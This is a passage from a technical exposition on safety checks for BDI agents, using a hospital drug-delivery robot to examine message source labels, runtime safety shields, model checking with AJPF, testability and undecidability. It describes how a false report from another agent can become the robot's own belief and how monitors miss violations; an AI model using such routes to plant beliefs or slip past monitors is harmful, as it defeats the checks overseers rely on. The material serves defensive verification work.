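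This is close to what Georgeff and Lansky wanted for s-101, and it suits the hospital robot, which can use agent7's report as a reason to ask the nurse station. But it protects the robot only if the robot's plans check the sender's name before acting. There is also a case for deleting some messages before they reach any plan. Vieira and colleagues point out that it may be inappropriate even to remember what some senders believe.

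### How a belief loses its source

Suppose another programmer adds a plan that notes that a corridor is open whenever someone reports its isolation lifted:

```
p6:  +lifted(Place) : true
       <- +open(Place).
```

Under the rules of Vieira and colleagues, a belief $b$ that a plan adds gets the label `self`:

$$bs' = bs + b[\mathsf{self}]$$

So agent7's false report leads to the belief `open(corridor_b)[self]`. A veto that ignores agent7 but accepts the robot's own conclusions would now allow p1. If agent7 later withdraws its report, the interpreter deletes `lifted(corridor_b)[agent7]`, but `open(corridor_b)[self]` remains unless a programmer has written a plan to remove it.

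The same thing happens in an example that Vieira and colleagues give for another purpose, in which three plans let two agents reach a shared belief. When one agent asks another to share the statement P, the second agent checks whether it already holds P with the label `self`. If it doesn't, it adds P, which gets that label, and neither agent checks whether P is true.

Vieira and colleagues prove that both agents eventually hold P with the label `self` as well as with the other's name, provided that SocAcc accepts the messages, neither agent neglects an event or intention forever, and no other plan interferes. So agent7 could turn its own claim into one of the hospital robot's beliefs just by asking.

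Passing a belief on also changes its source label. If the hospital robot tells a porter robot that the isolation is over, the porter robot stores the statement with the hospital robot as its source. If the porter robot trusts the hospital robot more than agent7, the claim becomes more credible without any new evidence.

Jason adds two more ways to lose a source. According to its release notes, a message that an agent sends to itself has had the sender `self` since version 1.3. Version 2.4 introduced the "signal", a message that raises an event in the receiver but stores no belief. If agent7 sends `lifted(corridor_b)` as a signal, p6 runs and records that the corridor is open, but the robot has no stored belief from agent7.

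A programmer can keep the source by storing it alongside the conclusion. Since version 2.6, Jason has had a notation for collecting all of a belief's labels in a list:

```
p6:  +lifted(Place) : true
       <- ?lifted(Place)[|Sources];
          +basis(open(Place), Sources);
          +open(Place).
```

The question mark makes the plan look up the belief and bind `Sources` to its list of labels. The veto can then check what `open(corridor_b)` is based on. If the original message was a signal, the lookup finds no belief and, unless another plan answers the query, p6 fails before it adds anything. The weakness is that every plan that draws a conclusion has to do the same, and also update the record when a source withdraws.

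Programmers can also write inference rules, such as `open(Place) :- lifted(Place)`. The formal semantics of Vieira and colleagues covers only stored statements, so it does not define which label such a conclusion has. It is safer to put the source inside the rule:

```
open(Place) :- lifted(Place)[nurse_station].
```

The robot then cannot draw the conclusion from agent7's report in the first place, so the label on the conclusion matters less.

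### True warnings from unknown senders

A strict source check can also reject information the robot needs. Suppose the hospital installs an air monitor in corridor C, and nobody adds it to the robot's list of approved senders. The monitor detects contaminated air and sends the robot a warning. SocAcc rejects the warning, and the robot drives into the corridor.

How reliable a sender has to be depends on what the robot would do with the information. Say a detour takes three minutes longer, and entering a contaminated corridor is as bad as a 600-minute delay. If the probability that the corridor is contaminated is $q$, the robot should take the detour when

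$$600\,q > 3, \qquad\text{that is, when } q > 0.5\%.$$

A warning that is right only one time in fifty is therefore reason enough to stay out. An all-clear must meet a much higher standard, because it has to bring the probability of danger below 0.5%. One that is wrong one time in a hundred isn't enough to act on by itself.

SocAcc can accept the warning `isolated` from any sender, but the all-clear `lifted` only from the nurse station. A single list of trusted senders for all messages would be too strict about warnings or too lenient about all-clears.

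If the robot accepts every warning, anyone could stop all deliveries by reporting every corridor as isolated. A false warning about the lift could also send a robot that takes the least bad plan into corridor B. To limit the damage, the robot could ask the nurse station about each unconfirmed warning and drop the warning if it is still unconfirmed after ten minutes. It could also refuse to treat an unconfirmed warning about one route as a reason to enter another that the nurse station has isolated.

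## Checks that continue while a plan runs

Suppose the hospital robot sets off for room 12 at 14:00. Corridor B is open, the robot's beliefs are correct, and p1 passes the veto. At 14:01, before the robot reaches the corridor, the nurse station announces that corridor B is isolated. The announcement is true and comes from an approved sender, so the robot stores it as a belief. But the interpreter has already tested the context of p1 and applied the veto, and it does not repeat either check. The robot therefore drives into the corridor even though it believes the corridor is isolated.

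Ferrando and Cardoso propose a safety shield, a monitor that records events while a plan runs and blocks any step that would break a stated requirement. A programmer could instead put a test before every step of every plan, but Ferrando and Cardoso point out that this makes the program much longer and that someone has to rewrite the tests whenever the requirement changes.

### Requirements about sequences of events

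A shield's record of events is its trace. The requirement is a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), which uses these operators:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds now and at every later point |
| $\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds now or at some later point |
| $\mathsf{X}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at the next point |
| $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ | $\psi$ holds now or later, and $\varphi$ holds until then |

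Shields are for safety properties, requirements that something bad never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave a formal definition. $P$ is a safety property if every infinite sequence $\sigma$ that breaks it satisfies

$$\exists i \ge 0\ \ \forall \beta:\ \ \sigma_i\,\beta \notin P$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ items of the sequence and $\beta$ is any continuation. In words, there is a point after which nothing that happens later can repair the violation. (Their sequences consist of program states, but the definition works the same way for events.)

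"The robot never enters an isolated corridor" is a safety property. "The robot eventually delivers every drug" is instead what Alpern and Schneider call a liveness property, because however long a patient has waited for a drug, the robot may still deliver it.

Because a monitor has only a finite trace, it can report that a safety property is broken or that the result is still open, but never that the property holds (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2022, *Safety Shields, an Automated Failure Handling Mechanism for BDI Agents*). Basin and colleagues (2012) cite a proof by Schneider that monitoring a program's execution can enforce only safety properties. Outside BDI languages, *VIGIL* (2026) applies the same kind of check to agents built on language models.

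### Blocking a step and trying another plan

In the 2023 version of safety shields, a programmer adds an annotation such as `@shield1[φ]` to a plan. The interpreter attaches a shield to the intention when it adopts the plan and removes the shield when the plan finishes. The shield also covers any subplans the plan calls. The shield stores the trace, the property $\varphi$, the intention as it was before the interpreter added the plan, and the identifiers of the plans the agent has already tried.

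When a shielded intention posts a goal, the interpreter looks for relevant plans with a changed version of the RelPlans function. Without the part that keeps track of earlier attempts, it is

$$\mathsf{RelPlans}(ps, te, S) = \{(p,\theta) \mid p \in ps,\ \{te\} \models \mathsf{TrEv}(p)\theta \ \text{ and }\ \forall s \in S:\ \sigma_s \cdot te \models \varphi_s\}$$

$S$ is the set of shields on the intention, and $\sigma_s \cdot te$ is a shield's trace with the new event appended. The last condition requires that this longer trace does not violate the shield's property.

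That condition does not depend on $p$, so if posting the goal would break the property, the condition fails for every plan and the function returns the empty set. The changed RelPlans therefore rejects the step itself, whereas a veto can remove p1 and leave p2. The agent then has to look for an alternative further down the stack, at the goal that the shielded plan was meant to achieve. Actions do not go through RelPlans, so a separate rule tests each action against the shields before the agent performs it.

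After blocking a step, the interpreter recovers in two stages:

1. **Restore.** It undoes what the shielded plan has done so far, in reverse order. It can reverse changes to beliefs automatically, but for actions the programmer has to supply a list of opposites.
2. **Retry.** It posts the plan's goal again and leaves out any plan it has already tried at that position in the stack, which prevents an endless loop. If no plan is left, the goal fails in the ordinary way.

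Ferrando and Cardoso demonstrate this with a rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. The rover starts at waypoint 1 and has to inspect barrels there and at waypoint 3. Its fast plan goes through waypoint 2, and its other plan through waypoint 4. A shield on the fast plan requires low radiation. If the rover measures high radiation at waypoint 2, the shield detects a violation, the rover drives back to waypoint 1, and the interpreter tries the other plan.

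The rover gets the reading only after reaching waypoint 2, so the shield shortens the exposure but does not prevent it. The printed formula, $\mathsf{G}(+\mathsf{rad(low)})$, is stricter than the description. Taken literally, it requires every event in the trace to be a low reading, so even the rover's first move would violate it. The formula $\mathsf{G}\,\neg{+\mathsf{rad(high)}}$ would match the description better.

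The prototype adds shields by rewriting the agent's plans before the agent starts. Rewriting about 1,000 plans took less than half a second. The overhead while the agent runs is "not negligible", but with a single shielded plan it grows only in proportion to the number of commands.

Nested shields add the most overhead, because every shield on the stack processes each command. If ten shielded plans call one another in a chain and each has 50 commands of its own, the shields process commands $50 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 10) = 2{,}750$ times in total. If the same ten plans ran separately, the total would be only 500. These experiments used placeholder actions, so they measure the shields' overhead rather than how well a real robot performs with them.

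### Suspending the intention instead

The 2023 shield would not keep the hospital robot out of corridor B, because it records only events from its own intention and the nurse station's notice comes from outside that intention. The rover does not have this problem because its plan includes steps that add each radiation reading to its beliefs.

*Reliable Intention Selection in BDI Agents with Recovery Shields* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2025) extends the trace to include events from the agent's other plans and from other agents. When a violation occurs, the interpreter now suspends the intention instead of treating the violation as a failure, and later checks whether the intention can resume. This suits obstacles that go away by themselves.

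The new shields check changes to beliefs and goals, not actions. Ferrando and Cardoso argue that an action's effects are often irreversible, unpredictable and specific to one kind of task, so each application needs its own code to recover from them. Changes to beliefs and goals are simpler because each has an opposite. The agent can add or remove a belief and adopt or drop a goal, but giving a patient a drug has no such simple opposite.

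Their first example is a plan that adds the belief $b$ and then posts the goal $g$, under the property

$$\mathsf{G}(+b \to \mathsf{X}\,{+c})$$

Whenever the agent adds $b$, the next event must be the addition of $c$, which comes from another agent or the environment. For the hospital robot, $b$ could record that it has asked for a door to open, $c$ could record that the door is open, and $g$ could be the goal of going through.

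After the robot adds $b$, the property is not yet satisfied, but $c$ may still come next. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, propose four verdicts for finite traces, which separate this situation from a final violation. Three of them occur here (`+!t` is the event that started the plan):

| Trace | Verdict |
|---|---|
| `+!t` | presumably true |
| `+!t, +b` | presumably false, since `+c` is still due |
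| `+!t, +b, +c` | presumably true |
| `+!t, +b, +!g` | false, whatever happens next |

The shield tests `+!g` before the interpreter adds it to the trace. Adding it would produce the trace in the last row, so the interpreter suspends the intention and leaves `+!g` out. When $c$ arrives, the trace becomes the one in the third row, and the robot can resume and go through the door.

### Whether a broken property can recover

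Under Alpern and Schneider's definition, once a trace violates a safety property, no continuation can repair the violation. The robot can resume when $c$ arrives only because the interpreter suspended the plan without adding `+!g` to the trace. If the interpreter had recorded `+!g` first, the robot would have waited at the door forever, even after $c$ arrived.

The interpreter can do this only for the agent's own steps, because an outside event has already happened by the time the interpreter processes it. For violations of this kind, Ferrando and Cardoso introduce recovery shields. When an outside event breaks a property, the interpreter finds the first position $j$ at which the trace $\sigma$ violates it. It then generates a condition for resuming:

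$$\psi = \bigwedge_{k=j}^{|\sigma|} \mathsf{gen}(\sigma[k]), \qquad \mathsf{gen}(+b) = \mathsf{F}(-b), \qquad \mathsf{gen}(-b) = \mathsf{F}(+b)$$

Goals work the same way. The agent may resume once it has observed the opposite of every event from the violation onwards.

Their second example requires that $g$ come directly after $b$. Before the agent can post $g$, outside events add $c$ and remove $d$. The agent must then wait until something removes $c$ and adds $d$ back, even if $c$ and $d$ are irrelevant to the plan. If $c$ meant that a nurse had come on duty, the robot would have to wait for the nurse's shift to end. Ferrando and Cardoso acknowledge that the condition may contain unnecessary requirements and that a suitable condition may not exist.

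Ferrando and Cardoso tested the method on a personal assistant with three agents: a human, an assistant and a dentist. The human asks the assistant to book the dentist for 15:00. One second later, the human tells the assistant that 15:00 is blocked, then withdraws the message five seconds after that. The assistant's plan has the shield $\mathsf{G}\,\neg{+\mathsf{blocked}(15)}$. When the block arrives, the interpreter suspends the plan and generates the recovery condition $\mathsf{F}(-\mathsf{blocked}(15))$. The plan resumes once the human withdraws the block, and Ferrando and Cardoso report that it completes the booking.

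In the printed program, however, the assistant first sends the request to the dentist, about a second before the block arrives. The dentist's agent waits one second and confirms, whether or not the assistant's plan is still running. The shield therefore holds back only the remaining steps, waiting for the confirmation and announcing that the booking succeeded. If the friend had not cancelled, the human would still have had a dentist's appointment at 15:00, and no step in the program cancels it.

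It is also unclear from the published rules how the plan could finish. When an intention resumes, the interpreter appends the events it observed during the suspension to the safety shield's old trace. That trace still contains `+blocked(15)` and still breaks the property, so the interpreter should suspend the plan again at the next check. The new recovery condition would cover both the block and its withdrawal, so the assistant would wait for the human to block 15:00 and unblock it a second time.

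Ferrando and Cardoso intend the recovery condition to restore the violated property, but they omit the proofs, and a violated safety property cannot be restored on the same trace. Since the test succeeded, the prototype presumably restarts the safety shield or ignores the old violation. Starting a new trace on resumption would be a reasonable fix if the agent first checked that its current beliefs made it safe to continue.

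### Isolation declared after p1 has begun

A better solution for the hospital robot is a property that only the robot's own steps can break. Nobody at the hospital wants to forbid the nurse station from isolating corridor B. The requirement is that the robot does not enter between the start of an isolation and its end:

$$\mathsf{G}\bigl(+\mathsf{isolated}(B) \to (\neg{+!\mathsf{enter}(B)}\ \mathsf{W}\ {-\mathsf{isolated}(B)})\bigr)$$

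$\mathsf{W}$ is "weak until", which works like $\mathsf{U}$ but also allows the isolation to never end. With $\mathsf{U}$, the formula would also require every isolation to end eventually, which is a liveness property that the robot cannot enforce.

The robot's program needs some changes:

```
@shield1[no_entry_while_isolated]
p1:  +!deliver(Item, Room) : holding(Item)
       <- !enter(corridor_b); drive(Room); !unload(Item, Room).

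p7:  +!enter(Place) : true      <- drive(Place).
p8:  +isolated(Place) : true    <- true.
p9:  -isolated(Place) : true    <- true.
```

Driving into the corridor is now a subgoal because the formal rules of 2025 check goals but not actions. Under those rules, a robot using the original p1 would have driven through the corridor and been stopped only at `!unload`. The prototype, however, checks before every command. Plans p8 and p9 do nothing when they run. They are included because, under the published rules, an event enters a shield's trace only when the interpreter selects a plan for it. Without p8, the interpreter would discard the isolation event and the shield would never record it.

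The delivery now goes like this:

1. At 14:00 the robot adopts p1, and the shield starts recording.
2. At 14:01 the notice arrives, p8 responds, and `+isolated(corridor_b)` enters the trace. The property is intact because the robot has not entered the corridor since the notice.
3. p1 tries to post `!enter(corridor_b)`. This would break the property, so the interpreter suspends p1 and keeps the event out of the trace.
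4. The nurse station withdraws the notice, p9 responds, and `-isolated(corridor_b)` enters the trace. The interpreter resumes p1, and the robot enters the corridor.

The veto is still needed alongside the shield. The shield's trace begins when the plan begins, so it omits an isolation that started yesterday, and the shield alone would let the robot in.

Suspension could also delay the drug for days, because the robot would wait outside the corridor until the isolation ended, even though the service lift was free. The 2023 shield could not have detected this violation, but it responds to the violations it does detect by trying another plan, which would suit the robot better. A programmer could combine the two designs by setting a time limit on the suspension, after which the interpreter drops p1 and tries the lift.

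If the notice arrives at 14:03, when the robot is already halfway along the corridor, the robot still drives to the end, because the shield checks only between steps and `drive(corridor_b)` is a single step. The shield does not stop the robot afterwards either, because the property above forbids only entering the corridor. The robot therefore continues to room 12 and may carry the infection with it.

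A cruder property that forbade the notice itself, like the one in the dentist example, could be worse. With that property, if the programmer had split the drive into short stretches, each with its own check, the robot would stop in the middle of the isolated corridor and stay there until the isolation ended.

The hospital would probably want the robot to leave by the nearest exit and wait for someone to disinfect it. The robot can do this only if a programmer has written a plan for doing so. Ferrando and Cardoso note that shields exclude options but add no knowledge about what to do instead.

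### What a shield leaves unchecked

A shield constrains only the annotated plan and the subplans it calls. If another programmer adds a cleaning plan that crosses corridor B and forgets the annotation, the robot still drives through the isolated corridor. The 2025 shields can record events from that plan, but they suspend only their own intentions. A script could add the annotation to every plan with the label `crosses(corridor_b)`, but it would miss any unlabelled plan.

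The 2025 version assumes that the agent observes every event the property mentions, which Ferrando and Cardoso name as a limitation. If the notice about corridor B gets lost, the trace contains no violation. They leave shields shared by several agents to future work, so a hospital could not yet use one to require that no more than one robot is in a corridor at a time. They also report no timings for this version. Since each shield now records events from all intentions, ten shielded plans with 50 events each would need 5,000 updates even without nesting, because each of the ten shields would record all 500 events.

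The formula may also fail to express what its author meant. In one of their examples, the agent must not book breakfast before 11:00 because of a fasting blood test at 10:00. The formula forbids the goal of booking breakfast but specifies no time, so while the plan is running the agent cannot book breakfast for the following day either.

A BDI shield also checks only one event ahead. Suppose corridor D is a dead end whose only exit leads back through corridor B. If the robot enters corridor D and someone then isolates corridor B, the shield stops the robot from leaving, but it could not have predicted this problem before the robot entered.

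Shields for reinforcement learning, which inspired Ferrando and Cardoso's design, can look further ahead. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) describes the classical kind, which guarantees that the agent never reaches a bad state and does not interfere with an agent that is already safe. The guarantee depends on a model of how the environment responds to the agent's actions, and according to a lecture at the programming conference ECOOP (2026), the method's central assumption is that an accurate model is available. For the dead end, the model would need to include the possibility that someone isolates corridor B while the robot is in corridor D. With that model, a shield that must rule out every risk would never let the robot enter corridor D. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* notes that absolute safety is often unattainable, so researchers have developed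 shields that limit the probability of harm instead.

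## What proofs and tests of a screened agent show

A safety shield checks only the run in progress. Before putting its robot into service, the hospital will want to know how the veto, the goal check and the source check perform in every run the robot could have. Engineers can try to prove how these checks will perform, or they can test the robot many times.

### Checking every run

Model checking is an automatic search through everything a system can do. The engineer states a property in temporal logic, and the model checker either confirms that every run has the property or produces a run that breaks it, called a counterexample. A survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), describes the standard method for a property $\varphi$ in linear temporal logic:

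1. Translate $\neg\varphi$ into an automaton, a simple machine that accepts exactly the runs that break $\varphi$.
2. Combine the automaton with a model of the system, so that each state of the combination pairs a state of one with a state of the other.
3. Search the combination for a reachable cycle that the automaton accepts. Such a cycle is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds.

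The model is usually a simplified description and may differ from the program that runs on the robot. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by checking the program itself. Its tool, Agent Java Pathfinder (AJPF), runs the agent's code on a modified Java virtual machine that can return to any point where the run could have gone differently and try the alternatives. The agents are written in GWENDOLEN, a BDI language similar to AgentSpeak, and the properties AJPF checks can refer to an agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and actions.

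The checker also needs a substitute for the outside world. Dennis and colleagues list the beliefs and messages that could reach the agent from outside. Each time the agent acts, the simulated environment sends it a random selection from the list, and the checker explores every possible selection. If the hospital robot's list contained three facts (whether corridor B is isolated, whether the lift works and whether Lee is on duty), the checker would have eight combinations to explore after each action, and with 20 facts it would have over a million.

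Dennis and colleagues treat reasoning as instantaneous to keep the search small, so the inputs change only when the agent acts. This could hide a fault in the hospital robot. Its original plan p1 begins with `drive(corridor_b)`, so the search would not include a run in which the isolation notice arrives after the robot adopts p1 but before it sets off. If p1 began with another action, such as closing the drug drawer, the search would include a run in which the notice arrives after that action, and the checker would find the counterexample.

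### Satellites that believe they are in position

The largest of the three systems that Dennis and colleagues checked controls satellites flying in formation in low Earth orbit. Its programmers had not written the code with verification in mind. These are some of the results, from a laptop with a 2.8 GHz processor:

| Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A satellite without faults eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
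| The same, if one thruster may break but is always repairable | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| If any of three thrusters may break, the satellite eventually believes that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| The leader never believes it has given one satellite two positions | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| The leader eventually believes that all four satellites have formed a square | 1,892 | 29 min 58 s |
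| Whenever the leader believes they are in a square, it eventually believes they are in a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

Most of these results depend on stated assumptions, for example that a satellite asking for a route eventually gets one, or that the other satellites always respond to the leader. Dennis and colleagues could not extend the second result to all three thrusters because the automaton for the longer property took too long to build. They also left out malicious agents and corrupted messages.

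The checking found faults that earlier tests had missed. The programmers had already tested the satellites in simulation, with a "gremlin" agent that broke components, and on physical models that people could push off course. Neither kind of test had shown what happened when information changed very quickly. For instance, a satellite might already have abandoned a manoeuvre when it learned that another thruster had broken, or a thruster it had just repaired might break again. Dennis and colleagues added plans for these cases.

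### From beliefs to the world

Every property in the table is about what a satellite believes. Dennis and colleagues chose this deliberately. They write $\Box$ for the operator $\mathsf{G}$ ("always") and $\mathbf{B}$ for "the agent believes", and they replace

$$\Box\,\neg\mathsf{bad} \qquad\text{with}\qquad \Box\,\mathbf{B}\,\neg\mathsf{bad}$$

The formula on the left means that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues paraphrase the one on the right as the agent never believing that something bad happens, but the formula requires the agent to believe at every moment that nothing bad is happening. This is stricter, because an agent with no belief either way would satisfy the paraphrase but not the formula. The strict and lenient vetoes differ in the same way.

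Their cruise control agent shows how much can depend on the difference between belief and fact. Loos and colleagues had already proved, with a theorem prover, that cars will not collide if each accelerates only when it is far enough behind the car in front. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that also tries to drive at the speed limit, and proved that it accelerates only if it believes the distance is safe:

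$$\Box(\mathbf{A}\,\mathsf{accelerate} \to \mathbf{B}\,\mathsf{safe})$$

$\mathbf{A}$ stands for an action by the agent. The belief `safe` comes from a calculation outside the agent, which Dennis and colleagues print as

$$x_f + \frac{v_f^2}{2b} + \Bigl(\frac{A}{b}+1\Bigr)\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2 \;<\; x_l + \frac{v_l^2}{2B}$$

Here $x_f$ and $v_f$ are the position and speed of the following car, and $x_l$ and $v_l$ those of the leading car. $A$ is the greatest acceleration, $b$ and $B$ are the weakest and strongest braking, and $\varepsilon$ is the reaction time. The formula leaves out the distance $\varepsilon v_f$ that the following car covers at its current speed before it reacts, so the last bracket should be $\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon v_f$.

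For two cars travelling at 30 metres per second, with invented values of $A=2$, $b=B=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, any gap over 35 centimetres is safe under the printed formula, whereas the corrected one requires about 21 metres. The error is probably a misprint. AJPF would prove the same property of the agent with either formula, because the agent receives only the result of the calculation.

For the hospital robot, an engineer could try to prove that it never sets off into corridor B while it believes the corridor is isolated:

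$$\Box(\mathbf{A}\,\mathsf{drive}(B) \to \neg\mathbf{B}\,\mathsf{isolated}(B))$$

(In AJPF, $\mathbf{A}\,\mathsf{drive}(B)$ stays true until the robot's next action, so the formula would also fail if the notice arrived while the robot was already in the corridor. Here it is true only at the moment the robot sets off.)

The hospital, however, wants the robot never to be in corridor B while the corridor really is isolated:

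$$\Box\,\neg(\mathsf{in}(B) \wedge \mathsf{isolated}(B))$$

This follows from the property of the program if three further statements are true:

- Whenever corridor B is isolated, the robot believes that it is.
- The robot is in corridor B only if it chose to drive there.
- No isolation begins while the robot is inside.

If the robot were in the isolated corridor, it would have driven in (by the second statement) when the isolation was already in force (by the third). It would then have believed that the corridor was isolated (by the first), which contradicts the property of the program.

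Dennis and colleagues make the same kind of argument about a rescue robot searching a three-by-three grid for a trapped person. They proved that the robot eventually believes either that it sees the person or that it has visited all nine squares. To conclude that it finds the person, they had to assume that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays still. If the person moves, that conclusion no longer follows, because the robot and the person might never be in the same square at the same time.

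Model checking the robot's program cannot prove anything about lost messages or when isolations happen. Suppose corridor B is isolated during 5% of deliveries, and the robot doesn't receive the notice in 2% of those cases. If the robot chooses p1 whenever that plan is allowed, it will enter the isolated corridor about once in 1,000 deliveries, even though the proof about its program is correct. Dennis and colleagues hoped to extend their method to calculate probabilities like this one. Even a proof of the hospital's own formula would not cover plan p4, which lets contaminated air through door 7 without the robot entering corridor B.

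A proof about beliefs is still useful because it can rule out the fault in the first run of this example, in which the robot knew about the isolation and drove in anyway. Dennis and colleagues argue that a proof about the world would need the same assumptions, but users might not notice them inside a complicated simulation. They add that the control system is often trusted already, so the open question is whether the agent decides as a human operator would with the same information.

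### When the plans change

Recent work uses AJPF in new settings but leaves this limit in place. *Safe-ROS* (2025) applies it to a BDI agent that serves as a robot's safety function. This is promising for screening because a small agent with one job should give the checker less to explore than a program that runs the whole robot. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends AJPF because it checks the agent's actual code in advance, without slowing the agent down. The paper's example property is that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. It also suggests translating properties into ordinary language so that people without training in logic can check them against what the system is supposed to do.

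A proof applies only to the program that the engineer checked. In *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) propose an agent that replaces actions that stop working, such as a Mars rover's usual way of moving between two points. They assume that the agent will need verifying again when its plans change, although they hope to find conditions under which this is unnecessary. The hospital would likewise have to repeat its proof after adding p4. If another agent sent the robot a new plan in a "tell-how" message and the check took an hour, the robot would have to wait an hour before using the plan.

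### How many runs a tester would need

Testing can use the real robot in the real building, so it doesn't need a model of either, but it covers only the runs that someone tries. In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) calculated the number of possible runs for a goal-plan tree with $d$ levels of goals. Every goal has $j$ applicable plans, and every plan above the lowest level has $k$ subgoals. In the examples below, plans with subgoals have one action before, between and after them, and lowest-level plans have a single action. Any action can succeed or fail.

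The number of runs depends heavily on what happens after a failure. Many BDI interpreters respond to a failed plan by trying another applicable plan, and the goal fails only when none is left. (Jason leaves the response to the programmer, who can program the same behaviour.) If each plan has $s$ successful runs and $f$ failed ones, the goal has

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{j} \frac{j!}{(j-i)!}\, f^{\,i-1} s \qquad\text{successful runs and}\qquad F = j!\,f^{\,j} \qquad\text{failed runs.}$$

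The term for $i$ counts the runs in which $i-1$ plans fail and the next one succeeds, in every possible order.

If each of the hospital robot's three delivery plans were a single action, then $s=f=1$. There would be $3+6+6=15$ successful runs and 6 failed ones, or 21 in total. Without retries there would be only 6. The numbers grow very fast in larger trees. The last column comes from Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, which uses a weaker standard of testing:

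| Plans per goal ($j$) | Subgoals per plan ($k$) | Levels of goals ($d$) | Runs without retries | Runs with retries | Tests to cover every branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 742 | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 141 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 7.9 million | 3.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 6,391 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 7.6 × 10¹² | 9.1 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 1,585 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 5.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸⁵ | 10,777 |

The tree in the first row has only 62 actions, and a run without failures uses 13 of them. At a million tests per second, trying all its runs with retries would take about nine months. No possible test programme could cover all the runs of the other trees. Ignoring runs with many failures does not help enough, because Winikoff and Cranefield still count about 10⁴⁸ runs of the tree in the second row in which at most a tenth of the actions fail.

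Removing the retries would make the robot easier to test but much more likely to fail. If each action has a 5% chance of failing, the main goal of the tree in the second row fails 72% of the time without retries and 0.81% of the time with them.

Winikoff and Cranefield call their perfectly regular trees unrealistic, but they also counted runs for less regular trees, including recursive ones, and the numbers were still enormous. Their analysis leaves out the effects of an agent switching between intentions, which would increase the count. It also counts two runs as one if they take the same steps with different values, such as delivering vitamins and delivering morphine.

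Someone also has to judge whether each run was acceptable, and whether the agent achieved its goal is a poor guide. Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of a traffic controller that achieves its goal by turning every light at a junction green. If the hospital robot gives up a delivery because the only route is through an isolated corridor, the run counts as failed, but the robot may have done what it should.

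Winikoff and Cranefield's standard, testing every path through the program, is very demanding. Winikoff reconsidered the question using branch coverage, which requires the tests to take every branch at least once but not in every combination. The first tree then needs only 141 tests, and all four examples become feasible to test.

Branch coverage can still miss a dangerous combination of branches. Suppose the robot reaches room 12 through corridor B or by lift, then either hands the drug to the patient or leaves it in a locked box. A test of corridor B with the box and a test of the lift with the handover together cover all four branches. Neither covers corridor B followed by a handover, the combination most likely to pass on an infection. Winikoff describes branch coverage as a minimum and notes arguments for the stricter standard when a system's history affects its behaviour, as an agent's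 does.

He also compared BDI programs with ordinary programs of similar size that contain a realistic number of error handlers. The BDI program needed more tests to cover every branch in all but the third of the four examples. In the second, it needed 6,391 tests and the ordinary program needed 1,801.

A model checker can sometimes avoid the explosion in the number of paths, because when two paths lead to the same state it needs to continue from that state only once. A tester who wants to cover every path has to run both to the end. But a BDI agent often keeps a record of what it has tried, so two paths that leave the robot in the same place may still lead to different states. In 2014, Winikoff and Cranefield thought that formal methods for agents were not yet ready for real applications, and Dennis and colleagues describe their own technology as very slow.

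### The argument from undecidability

Some limits do not depend on the speed of the computer. Suppose a programmer gives the robot this plan:

```
p10:  +!deliver(Item, Room) : true
        <- !run_program(q); drive(corridor_b).
```

The subgoal runs some other program, q, which never moves the robot. If the robot adopts p10, it enters corridor B if and only if q finishes. A procedure that could decide for every such plan whether the robot enters the corridor could therefore decide for every program whether it finishes, and Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no procedure can do this. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows more generally that no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

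This argument shows that screening plans for harm is impossible only if several premises hold. The plan language has to be powerful enough to express any computation, with no limit on memory. The property being screened for has to concern what the plan does rather than how it is written, since a simple search can decide whether the text of a plan contains `drive(corridor_b)`. And the screening procedure has to give a correct yes or no for every possible plan. A designer can give up any of these premises, though doing so has drawbacks.

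One option is to restrict the plan language, as Yadav and Sardina (2012) do in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, where each plan is a single action and the world has finitely many states. Their logic can express whether an agent with certain plans and goals can guarantee a result whatever the other agents do. In their example, two players compete to bring a piece of gold to a depot. One player can guarantee a win if it has plans for moving, picking up gold and dropping it, but it may lose if it lacks the plans for picking up gold.

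In this language, the hospital would have to split p1 into separate plans for driving through the corridor, driving to the room and unloading. None of them would represent the whole delivery, so a metalevel plan could no longer assess the delivery's total cost or danger before it began.

A designer can also keep the full language and check a finite model. AJPF assumes that a run contains only finitely many different states. Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to a real robot either, because its memory is finite, but a single kilobyte can be in about 10²⁴⁶⁶ different states, too many to check one by one. In practice, the engineer has to choose a much smaller model, and the result covers only that model. The proof about the rescue robot was for a grid of nine squares, and a larger grid would need another proof.

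*Composable Verification Pipelines for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mendez and Brännström, 2026) reduces the task further. Its program checks one finite sequence of actions, with the states before and after each action, against fixed rules. The check always finishes, but it covers only that sequence, and if the robot has not yet acted, someone has to predict the states. A person who did not think of the airflow through door 7 would leave it out. Runtime monitoring also avoids the theorem by judging only the events of the current run.

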